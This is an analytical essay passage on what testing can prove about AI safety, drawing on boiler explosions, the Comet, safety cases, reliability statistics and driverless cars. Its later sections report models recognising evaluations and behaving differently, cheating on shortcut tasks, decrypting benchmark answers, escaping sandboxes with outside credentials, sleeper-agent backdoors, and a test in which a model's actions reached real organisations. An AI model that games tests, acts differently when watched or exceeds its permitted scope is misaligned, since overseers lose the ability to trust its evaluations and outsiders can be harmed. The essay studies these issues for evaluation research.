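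Part of the trouble was that people were confident in wrong theories of the explosions. Some thought that water in an overheated boiler broke down into hydrogen and oxygen, and that the hydrogen then exploded. Others thought that cold water pumped onto hot metal flashed into steam at enormous pressure. Between 1831 and 1836, the Franklin Institute, a society of scientists and craftsmen in Philadelphia, tested these ideas with federal money. Its researchers found no sign that the water broke down, and the more water they injected into a hot boiler, the further the pressure fell. They also burst boilers in an abandoned quarry and learned that a slow rise in pressure could be as destructive as a sudden one. Few people on the rivers heard about the findings. Apart from publishing the report in its journal, the Institute had only 500 copies printed. The findings reached a wider public in 1849,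 when the Commissioner of Patents published long extracts.

### What ended the explosions

Steamboat travel was nevertheless becoming safer, as some passengers thought, even as newspapers correctly reported more and more disasters. The yearly figures that Langlois and colleagues compiled for the western rivers average about 44 explosions per billion person-miles in 1825–29 and about 8 in 1848–52. Between 1825 and 1852, explosions rose from 4 a year to 16 because traffic grew roughly fortyfold.

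Many small improvements in workshops and on boats contributed to this, including the "doctor" pump. Boatmen knew that explosions often followed low water, though they were mistaken about why, and that most explosions happened at or near a dock. The main engine drove the older pumps, so a boat that stopped for passengers stopped pumping water into its boilers while the fires kept burning. The doctor pump ran separately, so it kept the water up even when the boat stopped. Like the restrictions on thalidomide, it worked whichever theory of the cause was true.

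The 1852 law added an annual test in which inspectors filled the boiler with water and raised the pressure to one and a half times the working pressure. Water hardly compresses, so a weak boiler would split or leak instead of exploding. A boiler that held had a factor of safety of at least 1.5 for steady pressure on that day, and inspectors could establish this without knowing what caused explosions. The law also required locked safety valves, an adequate water supply and licensed engineers. From 1853 to 1860 there were on average about 2 explosions per billion person-miles. Langlois and colleagues estimate that the 1853 rate would have been 9.5 without the law, instead of 2.2, and that the 1838 law had no measurable effect.

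Langlois and colleagues suggest that federally funded research may have saved more lives than federal rules. Their statistics cannot settle this, because they capture both research and shop-floor improvement as a steady trend over time. Explosions became rare before people agreed on what caused them. Scientific American's *Cause of Boiler Explosions* includes a letter whose writer noted how rare explosions had become under the new law but was still guessing at the cause. Better science also did not guarantee a better device. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) recounts the failure of a research-based safety guard that the Treasury introduced on steamboats after 1852.

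This history fits Leveson's account only in part. Careful practice and a crude test greatly reduced the risk on the rivers before the theory was settled, but substantial risk remained. A test could not account for later changes to a boiler. In April 1865, workers at Vicksburg hurriedly replaced a bulging section of the *Sultana*'s boiler with thinner plate. The boiler exploded a few days later, killing probably more than 1,500 people, many of them Union soldiers on their way home from prison camps.

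On land, boiler explosions became more frequent. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* reports that 170 boilers exploded in the United States in 1880, killing 259 people, and that by the end of the century the average was about one explosion a day. In March 1905, an old boiler shot through the roof of a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and 58 people died. An inspector had examined the boiler the previous December. Officials blamed a hidden defect, which an inspector relying on sight alone could easily have missed.

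Massachusetts then adopted strict rules, and in 1915 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a code that most states eventually wrote into law. Thomson (2013), in *Learning from Ignorance*, puts the rate of explosions at effectively zero by about 1970, even though power stations were by then using steam at about 16 times the highest pressures common in the nineteenth century. He credits better operation, steel and welding, new ways of finding cracks inside metal, and a theory of how metal fractures. Codes and inspection spread what engineers had learned, but crack detection and fracture theory dealt with hidden weaknesses that inspectors in 1905 could not see, so Leveson is right that explosions could not be nearly eliminated until the science advanced.

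### The Comet

By the 1950s engineers knew much about metal fatigue, the growth of cracks under repeated loads, and de Havilland tested for it when it built the Comet, the first jet airliner. The Comet entered service in May 1952. It flew about twice as high as most propeller airliners, so its cabin had to hold a pressure 8.25 pounds per square inch above that of the air outside, about 50 percent more than usual. De Havilland first loaded a test section of the cabin to twice that pressure. It then pressurised the same section repeatedly, and the metal lasted about 18,000 cycles. The company expected an airliner to make about 10,000 flights in its life.

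On 10 January 1954 a Comet broke up near the island of Elba after 1,290 pressurised flights, killing all 35 people on board. Nobody knew why, so engineers made dozens of changes to deal with fire and every other cause they could think of, and flights resumed on 23 March. On 8 April another Comet broke up near Naples after about 900 pressurised flights, killing 21 people.

The Royal Aircraft Establishment at Farnborough put a complete Comet airliner in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered its cabin pressure to simulate flights. The cabin split after the equivalent of 3,057 flights, including those the aircraft had actually made. The break started from a fatigue crack at the corner of a window opening. The measured stress at such corners was about 70 per cent of what the metal could bear, far more than the designers had assumed. Wreckage that the navy recovered from the seabed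 off Elba had failed in a similar way.

The investigators also worked out why the earlier fatigue test had been so misleading. The test section had first been loaded to double pressure, which was a sound check on its strength but slightly stretched the metal at the window corners. When the pressure came off, the surrounding metal squeezed those corners, which slowed the growth of cracks in later cycles. No airliner in service had been through such a high pressure, so the test section resisted fatigue better than the airliners it represented.

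A larger safety margin might have helped, but de Havilland thought the Comet already had one. The Comet's cabin pressure was higher than that of airliners with an established record, and at that pressure a fault that older cabins might have tolerated became fatal. Afterwards manufacturers tested complete cabins for fatigue and used separate ones for strength tests. A redesigned Comet began carrying passengers across the Atlantic in October 1958.

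### What the missing knowledge cost

Designers who used the Stanford results knew how 48 propeller shapes performed and roughly how a model's performance differed from a full-size propeller's. They could not calculate the flow of air around a blade, so they had to spend time testing in a wind tunnel. A careful steamboat owner in 1853 knew what pressure the boiler had held that year and that low water was dangerous, but not exactly why boilers burst. That was enough for fairly responsible use. Most of this knowledge had come from wrecks, though, and owners in the 1820s had carried passengers without it. De Havilland knew far more about its aircraft than any boilermaker knew about a boiler, but it did not know how high the stress was at the corners of the windows, and 56 people died as a result.

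Engineers could have learned much of this without the accidents. The quarry tests took place about fifteen years after the first deaths, but they did not require a disaster first. The test at Farnborough used one aeroplane and a tank of water, and de Havilland could in principle have run it before the aeroplane carried passengers, though no manufacturer then did so routinely. This is easy to say in hindsight, when everyone knows what to test for. Even so, the engineers who fared best in these episodes had tested their designs under the conditions of actual use with nobody on board, while the others learned from accidents.

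### Making the argument before the accident

Regulators in several hazardous industries now require companies to produce a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. In July 1988, a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 men. The night shift had started a pump without knowing that other workers had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended that every offshore operator submit a safety case for its installations, and Britain required this by law in 1992.

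*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common form of safety case, in which an argument connects a claim to the evidence for it. For a steamboat, the claim might be that the boiler can run at 110 pounds per square inch for the next year, and the evidence that it held 165 in a water test last week. To connect the two, someone has to argue that the test covers every way the boiler could fail. That argument is wrong, because a cold-water test doesn't show what happens when the iron overheats. The owner needs separate evidence that the pumps will keep enough water in the boiler.

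Engineers can therefore make a successful safety case without a complete theory of the system if they list the hazards, give reasons to think each one is under control, and state their assumptions. De Havilland's case would have had to assume that the test section aged like the cabins in service. A sceptical reviewer might have asked whether loading the section to double pressure had changed it, although the answer was far from obvious in 1952. Feakins and colleagues stress that engineers should start the case when development begins and keep revising it until the system is retired, because only then could they catch a repair like the *Sultana*'s.

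Lee and colleagues point out that the traditional method relies on precise specifications, predictable behaviour and known ways of failing. Large AI models have few of these, so their developers can copy the form of a safety case much more easily than they can justify the confidence that engineers place in one.

The method also fails when the people writing the case have already made up their minds. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for a case that rubber-stamps a decision. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died, although the aircraft had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that those involved had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for about thirty years. The contractor had presented the work as finished with about 40 per cent of the hazards still open.

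## How much can testing and field experience establish?

The people responsible for the Nimrod aircraft treated thirty years of flying as proof that it was safe. Statisticians can calculate how strong the evidence from a long record is. It can be very strong for ordinary failures, but for rare disasters it is usually much weaker than people expect.

### The rule of three

Suppose that a system fails on each trial with probability p, and that the result of one trial doesn't affect the next. The probability that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this probability 5 per cent. If the true rate were any higher, a clean run of that length would happen less than one time in twenty. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

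(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3 / n

If a system completes n trials without a failure, a tester can claim with 95% confidence that its failure rate is at most about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The limit is about one in 1,000 after 3,000 trials without a failure, and one in a million after 3 million. If the tester sees a single failure, the 3 becomes about 4.7.

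A model that answers a billion requests a day could still fail 1,000 times a day after passing 3 million tests in a row. If it had passed only 3,000, it could fail a million times a day. To claim at most one failure a day, the developer needs 3 billion passes in a row, which is three days of traffic. To claim at most one a year, the developer needs about 1.1 trillion, or three years of traffic.

The rule assumes that the tests resemble real use, that the developer releases the same system it tested, that the trials are independent, and that the system does not behave differently because someone is testing it. More elaborate methods relax some of these assumptions, but they all need some assumptions of this kind.

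### One failure in a billion hours

Aircraft engineers faced this problem when they began to rely on software for flight controls. Civil airliners are usually required to have less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a calculation that even this rate leaves about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. By the rule of three, a manufacturer would need 3 billion failure-free hours to demonstrate that rate, which is more than 340,000 years for a single aircraft.

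Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result by a different route. Imagine an observer who starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate and watches it run for t₀ hours without a failure. The probability that it will run for another t hours is then

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A thousand hours of operation without failure justify even odds that the next thousand will also be free of failure. The same ratio holds for longer periods, so even odds on a billion hours require a billion hours of observation. A team that will test for only 1,000 hours but wants even odds on a million essentially has to believe, before testing starts, that the system can run that long without failing.

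Programmers can fix the faults they find, but this helps less and less over time because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first, leaving those that rarely cause them. In one military-style command and control system, making the average time between failures 3.6 times longer took almost twelve times as much testing in total. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault.

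In the same year, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considered a stricter target, a one in a billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. They calculated that observing just the first failure would take over a million years with one copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Some engineers hoped to avoid such long tests by having separate teams write several versions of a program, which would then vote on the output. But experiments had found that such versions tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, so engineers could not multiply the versions' failure rates to estimate the system's.

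The target is easier to demonstrate for systems that people rarely use. It is so hard to demonstrate for a flight computer because the computer handles about ten inputs a second. By Butler and Finelli's figures, a system that receives one input a day would need only about 1.3 years of testing for the same target, if engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second.

AI developers can also run many copies of a model at once, so billions of trials are expensive but no longer unrealistic. Looking back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, noted that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, and that engineers now had to worry more about whether they could trust the test equipment and the program that marks the answers. The same problem arises with a language model, because a person or program has to judge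 whether each of 3 billion answers was harmful. If the judge misses an unfamiliar kind of harm, the test record won't show it.

Littlewood and Strigini also denied ever setting a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system and on how much evidence people can feasibly collect. When the evidence falls short, they think the honest options are to refuse deployment, to deploy with limited confidence, or to openly accept a weaker requirement as a political decision about risk.

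### Adding what engineers know about the design

If testing cannot provide enough confidence in a system, that confidence has to come from knowledge of its design. Mechanical engineers have a good deal of this knowledge. They know, for example, that a boiler that holds at 165 pounds per square inch will also hold at 110, other things being equal, because lower pressure puts less stress on the metal. Software engineers can rarely reason this way, because software failures are caused by particular combinations of inputs, and there is often no single quantity, like pressure, that a tester can increase to find the weak points.

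Bayesian statistics can combine prior knowledge with a test record, but the assessor must normally assign a probability to every possible failure rate. Inventing those probabilities may build false confidence into the answer. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, avoid this with conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only what they can defend, for example "I am 90 per cent confident that this car meets its design goal", and then uses the least favourable of the infinitely many sets of probabilities that fit that statement.

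For a car that has driven n miles without a death, the least favourable case has a simple form. If the car is good, it only just meets the design goal, a death rate of ε per mile. If it is bad, it is only just worse than the limit p that its maker claims, so that it has the best possible chance of getting through the test unnoticed. With a starting confidence of θ, the confidence that the car is within the limit is at least

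θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Zhao and colleagues set p at the 2013 death rate for American drivers, 1.09 per 100 million miles, and the design goal ε at a hundredth of that. An assessor who starts out 90 per cent confident that the car meets the design goal needs 69 million miles without a death to become 95 per cent confident that it is as safe as a human driver. An assessor who starts out 10 per cent confident needs 476 million. The rule of three, which ignores prior knowledge, gives 275 million. Under these assumptions, no number of miles without a death could justify a claim stricter than ε, because the assessor had no initial reason to believe one.

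So the result depends heavily on where the 90 per cent came from. For a car, Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could come from a simple safety system that stops the vehicle without using machine learning, and that engineers can verify by conventional methods. Developers can do something similar with the ordinary software around a language model. For example, a program that refuses any payment over £100 is short enough to check line by line. A figure like 90 per cent is much harder to defend for the model's own behaviour, because nobody can verify its design that way.

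A later extension of the method showed that vague failure records can make an assessor overconfident, even when the calculations are cautious. A car's safety monitor can fail by missing a danger or by intervening when there is none, and a log may record only that it failed. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) compares two assessors who make the same weak assumptions and see the same single failure. The assessor with the vague log can regain 95 per cent confidence after enough further successes, but the one who knows which kind of failure it was never can, because the assumptions allow that an adequate monitor would almost never fail in that way. An AI developer who counts all "harmful outputs" in one total could make the same mistake.

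### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are a useful case because the companies that run them report crashes, and there are good records of how human drivers do. In 2016, when Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, asked how many would be enough. At the human death rate, the rule of three gives

3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. They worked out that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years. To measure the death rate to within 20 per cent, instead of only showing that it is below a limit, the same fleet would need 8.8 billion miles and about 400 years. Injuries are some 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles could be enough to establish an acceptable injury rate.

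Google's project became Waymo, whose cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026. Waymo calculates that they had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes, and 95 per cent fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The second figure implies about 3 deaths-or-serious-injury crashes instead of about 58, a difference too large to plausibly be due to chance.

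Outside researchers found similar results for an earlier period. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the American road safety institute IIHS, reports that Waymo's cars had 81 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers over about 50 million miles. For all police-reportable crashes, the difference varied by city, from 76 per cent fewer in Phoenix to 4 per cent more in Austin, where the sample was small. Jacobs, in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, adds that half of Waymo's crashes in that study were on streets with speed limits under 25 miles an hour, compared with 8 per cent of human drivers' crashes. Crashes at low speed are usually less severe, so slower roads may explain some of Waymo's advantage.

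The evidence on deaths is much thinner. Waymo's distance is almost exactly the one that Kalra and Paddock asked for, but the record is not free of deaths. Humanoid Liability's *waymo 2025 incident tracker* lists a fatal collision in San Francisco on 19 January 2025 that involved several vehicles, one of them a driverless Waymo. (Being involved does not mean being at fault.) Waymo's headline figures put deaths and serious injuries in one category, so they do not give a separate death rate. Even if that was the only death, the upper bound would be

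4.74 / 271.3 million ≈ 1.75 deaths per 100 million miles

This is higher than the human rate of 1.09, so nobody can show from deaths alone that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. The comparison is slightly unfair to Waymo because it counts the whole of a crash against the company even though other vehicles were involved. Given how few serious injuries there have been, it would be surprising if the cars killed people more often than human drivers do. But that inference depends on how closely serious injuries track deaths, and the same kind of inference from a related measurement misled the cardiologists in CAST.

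More deaths would raise the requirement steeply. Zhao and colleagues consider a fleet that has had 43 deaths. Showing that it is 20 per cent safer than human drivers would take about 5 billion miles under the classical calculation, and about 79 billion under conservative Bayesian inference that starts from 90 per cent confidence in the design goal.

### What the averages missed

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their freeway operations an "imminent hazard". *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 on 5 November, and that another, in San Francisco, had tried to drive around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Similar incidents in May had led to an earlier restriction.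 Waymo then changed its system and gradually resumed freeway rides from late July, but its cars kept driving into construction zones. Waymo has now paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets, and says that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit.

The 82 per cent figure could not have revealed this problem. Waymo's human benchmarks exclude freeways, and its headline measures count injuries and airbag deployments, so a car that drives past a road crew without touching anyone does not affect them. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) quotes the department's concern about closures "where construction workers, vehicles and equipment are present". An average over all road users does not show the risk those workers face.

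Even a well-designed count would provide little evidence about conditions this unusual. Suppose a car meets a closed freeway lane once in every 100,000 miles. Ten million freeway miles would then include only about 100 closures, and a perfect record would still be compatible with a failure rate of 3 per cent. The upper bound on the failure rate depends on how many closures the car met, so millions of uneventful miles elsewhere do not lower it. A company can get far more evidence by building closures on a test track, but only if it has anticipated them.

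The software also changes as the miles accumulate. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that this makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from Waymo's totals. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes the strict position that testing supports a claim about reliability only if the software version is the same. That rule would exclude a lot of useful evidence, and Zhao and colleagues calculate how much of it an assessor can keep. Suppose a car's first version has driven 69 million clean miles. If the maker is certain that an update is no worse, all of those miles count and no more are needed. If the maker is 99 per cent sure, the new version must drive about 19 million clean miles. If the maker is 80 per cent sure, the new version must drive about 170 million.

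The last figure is more than twice what the first version needed because the assessor had 90 per cent confidence in the first version's design, but has confidence in the update only through the comparison between the two. Developers often retrain and adjust language models, and they seldom have a good basis for being 99 per cent sure that a new version is no worse in any respect that matters.

### Forecasting answers that no test has produced

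Language models have one advantage over cars in testing, which is that a developer can often calculate how likely a model was to give a harmful answer even when it gave a harmless one, whereas a car either crashes or doesn't. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses these probabilities to predict behaviour that did not appear in testing.

In a hypothetical example, a developer estimates the chance that each of 10,000 prompts will produce a certain harmful answer. For one prompt in 10 the chance is at least 10⁻¹⁶. For one in 100 it is at least 10⁻⁸, for one in 1,000 at least 10⁻⁴, and for one in 10,000 at least 10⁻². Each time the prompts become ten times rarer, the exponent halves. Sending each prompt once would almost certainly have produced no harmful answers. But if the pattern continues, one prompt in 100,000 will produce the harmful answer at least one time in ten, and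 a model that receives a billion requests a day will receive 10,000 such prompts.

The researchers tested forecasts like this against a much larger set of prompts that they had held back. They compared two methods. The Gumbel-tail method uses the statistics of extreme events to fit a curve to the highest probabilities in the sample, while the log-normal method assumes that the probabilities follow a log-normal distribution. In every setting they tried, the Gumbel-tail method predicted how often prompts would exceed a given danger level, even when no prompt in the evaluation had reached it. The log-normal method slightly underestimated how dangerous the worst prompts would be, so it greatly underestimated how many dangerous prompts there would be.

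That contrast shows that forecasts from small samples can work, but also that a reasonable-looking assumption can make them badly wrong in the dangerous direction. Before release, a developer would have no larger set of prompts to check the forecasts against. The probability of any complete answer is tiny, so for these forecasts the researchers measured the probability of important keywords instead, but an answer can contain the right keywords without being usable.

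Forecasting works when danger increases gradually from prompt to prompt. Like ordinary testing, it would miss a model that misbehaves only in response to one particular phrase. Proofs that no such phrase exists are available only for limited cases.

Forecasts and simple bounds are also reliable only if the developer has run as many independent trials as it thinks. Suppose a company generates its 3 million test prompts by rewording 3,000 originals. If the model treats every version of an original alike, the company has effectively run only 3,000 trials, and it can claim a failure rate of one in 1,000 instead of one in a million. Customers are not independent either. When one of them finds a prompt that gets around a safeguard, thousands of others may copy it the same day, so a failure that had been one in a billion can become common within days.

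If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, even 3 billion tests without a failure put an upper bound only on its failure rate in tests, not in use.

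## Where do the comparisons with drugs and machines fail?

Every drug trial and engineering test depends on the assumption that results in the test will carry over to real use. Doctors worry that people in trials behave differently, so they often hide who is getting the drug and who is getting the placebo, but the drug itself acts on the body in the same way whether or not the patient is in a trial. A language model can pick up signs of a test and respond to them. If it does, its behaviour in the test may not carry over to real use.

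Engineers have built machines that behave differently when tested. For several years before 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected the official emissions test and switched to a cleaner setting. On the road, some of them emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which researchers discovered by measuring the exhaust on real drives. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but a language model can learn in training to detect tests and behave differently during them without anyone intending it.

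### How often do models recognise a test?

Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. In 2025 Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell the two kinds apart. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for humans.

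A model that can recognise a test when asked may not consider whether it is being tested unless prompted. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) analyses prompted and unprompted recognition separately. Some models do raise the possibility unprompted. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that the model, released in 2025, told its testers it thought it was being tested, or refused to answer, about 13 per cent of the time.

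A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, describes a search for such cases. An automated auditor put the model through invented situations, and the researchers removed those that mentioned testing. Just before each reply, they used an activation verbaliser, which turns the model's internal activity into short descriptions in plain English. They found signs that the model was treating the situation as a test in 7.6 per cent of its turns, and in most of these its text didn't say so. Another 9.4 per cent were ambiguous. In about 2,700 turns from real programming sessions, they found such signs in seven, or 0.3 per cent.

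In one invented conversation, a user of a darknet shop asked the model to buy weapons-grade uranium. The model refused and discussed nuclear proliferation in its reasoning, but the verbaliser described the exchange as a safety evaluation. The verbaliser's readings are rough. A separate probe for test awareness agreed with them only weakly, and Anthropic notes that high-stakes real work might produce more false alarms than its programming sessions did.

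Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and that it recognises a share r of n tests and passes all n. Only the remaining tests count, and the rule of three gives

failure rate when it sees no test ≤ 3 / (n × (1 − r))

The bound rises by only about 8 per cent if r is 7.6 per cent, but if r is 99 per cent, 3 million clean tests support a limit of one in 10,000 instead of one in a million. The average can also be misleading, because Anthropic found unspoken awareness especially often in scenarios where the model faced shutdown or had a lot of autonomy in a high-stakes situation. Those tests matter most for detecting a misaligned model. The model's scores on them were not obviously different from its scores on others, which is somewhat reassuring.

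### Does recognising a test change what a model does?

Anthropic tested this by suppressing the model's awareness of being tested. Researchers recorded the model's internal activity on pairs of similar prompts, only one of which involved an agent recognising a test. They subtracted one recording from the other to find a pattern associated with recognising a test, then weakened that pattern while rerunning the audits. Any interference might change behaviour, so as a placebo they also tried irrelevant patterns, such as the difference between a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it.

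Suppressing test awareness moderately increased misbehaviour, mostly cooperation with people trying to misuse the model. Deception increased only slightly, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it. Even then, the model misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without any interference. The team ran this experiment on an early version of Mythos Preview, not the final one.

The result could mean that the model behaves worse when it detects no test. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, quotes a milder explanation that Anthropic offered for a similar result with Opus 4.6. Considering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, and it might do this in real use too. thezvi says this should not be very hard to check. Researchers could suppress the same pattern while the model responds to real attempts at misuse. If the model became more cooperative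 there as well, the milder explanation would be more plausible.

Later models show more awareness of being tested. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites a figure from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43 per cent of audit transcripts, internal readings linked test awareness to a choice the model made, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. (The 7.6 per cent for Mythos Preview isn't comparable, because it counts single turns and comes from a different method.) The card gives little information about whether these choices were better or worse than they would otherwise have been, or by how much. cheema is right to object, because readers need that information to decide how far to discount the audit. OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, also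 reports more signs of awareness than in the previous model.

An informal experiment by peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, suggests that telling a model it is being tested can greatly change its behaviour. The task was designed so that models could cheat by taking a shortcut. When peralice added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while Fable 5.1's hardly changed, from 57 to 53 per cent. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

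Still, models' suspicion that they are being tested makes one of Anthropic's better results harder to interpret. The company ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed test environment, and most could be solved only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of the scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for Mythos 5. But the 5.2 models also voiced suspicion of testing more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic says this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict. The improvement may reflect better behaviour, better recognition of traps, or both, and the scores alone can't separate the two.

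Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. In November 2026 Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI tested whether six models respect warnings, then compared the results with the models' behaviour in similar situations in anonymised records from Codex, the company's programming tool. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Their written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of test cases, compared with 4.6 to 23.5 per cent in real use.

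The models' guesses about the test's purpose seem to have mattered more than whether they recognised it as a test. A model succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time when it correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8 per cent when it guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in its material. In the second case, it may have mistaken the warning for one of those instructions. The test cases only approximately matched real ones, and six models is a small sample. Even so, a developer can't correct for test awareness by assuming that real behaviour is always somewhat worse than the test score.

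Tests of ability have the same problem. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised that it was taking a web-search test and decrypted the test's answers.

### Sleeper agents

Even before these measurements, there was concern that a model might hide bad behaviour until the right moment. In January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published an experiment in which they trained language models to behave badly only when a certain trigger appeared. The hidden behaviour often survived the standard safety training of the time, and one kind of safety training seemed to teach the models to recognise their triggers better, which made the behaviour harder to find.

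Barez and colleagues still cite the study when they argue that safety measures based on behaviour alone can fail against deception. The study showed that good behaviour after safety training is weak evidence that the training removed a hidden fault. However, the researchers had built the deceptive behaviour into the models, so the study did not show that it arises by itself. Models and training methods have also changed since.

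### More inputs than anyone can test

A doctor's main choice with lithium is the dose, which is a single number, and Durand and Lesley could describe a propeller by five features. A language model accepts any text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible prompts only ten tokens long is

50,000¹⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁷

Propellers with similar shapes perform similarly, but similar prompts often lead to different results. Konrad and colleagues cite a field experiment in which AI helped consultants with many tasks. On one complex task beyond the AI's abilities, however, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct answer than those who didn't. Test results for one task are therefore poor evidence of how an AI will perform on another, even within the same job.

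A model's response to the first message may also not show how it will behave later in the conversation. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes the company's warning that people extract harmful information by escalating gradually, so a model that handles the first message well may fail by the fifth. Nobody on a steamboat was trying to find a sequence of pressures that would split the boiler. Developers can recover much of the engineer's advantage by narrowing the inputs, for example by having the model read only forms with fixed fields.

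### The same fault in every copy

Every copy of a model has the same parameters, so a fault in one is in all of them. To some extent this is also true of drugs and aircraft. Every thalidomide tablet was dangerous to an embryo, and every Comet had the same windows. But patients' bodies differ and cracks grow at different speeds, so the failures were spread over months or years, and people had some chance to notice the first ones.

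Suppose 100 companies each rely on an AI tool that fails on 1 per cent of days. On average, one company a day has a failure. If the tools are different and fail independently, ten or more companies will fail on the same day about once in 13 million days. If all 100 use the same model and the same event triggers its fault, they will all fail together about once in 100 days. The average failure rate is the same in both cases, so measuring only the average can't reveal the difference. Hospitals or banks may cope easily with one failure a day among them but not with 100 at once.

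### Harm that a trial cannot contain

Doctors can learn from harm in a trial because the harm is limited. The people at risk have agreed to take part, and researchers can stop the trial when the results look bad, as they did with beta-carotene. A capable AI model can harm people outside its test. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had switched off the safeguards Anthropic uses on its public models and deliberately allowed internet access. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in 9 of the 43 runs the model took actions that went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations.

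The institute no longer gives models internet access as standard in these tests. Anthropic now assesses the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" instead of "very low". According to its August 2026 Risk Report, incidents in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. Such incidents leave testers with a difficult choice, because sealing the test environment protects outsiders from the damage a realistic test can do, but gives weaker evidence, since the environment's oddities help a model to recognise the test.

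Some damage is permanent. A hospital can restore deleted records from a backup, but nobody can recall private data from the internet once others have copied it. When the harm is permanent, a developer can't rely on early failures to find out where the limits are. De Havilland was able to redesign the Comet after two crashes because the damage from each was limited to one aeroplane.

### A product that changes after its test

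An approved drug contains what the trial participants took, but customers may get a different AI model from the one evaluators tested. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi notes that METR, an independent evaluator, tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the version Anthropic released. The difference probably made this test stricter, but nothing guarantees that it will in other cases.

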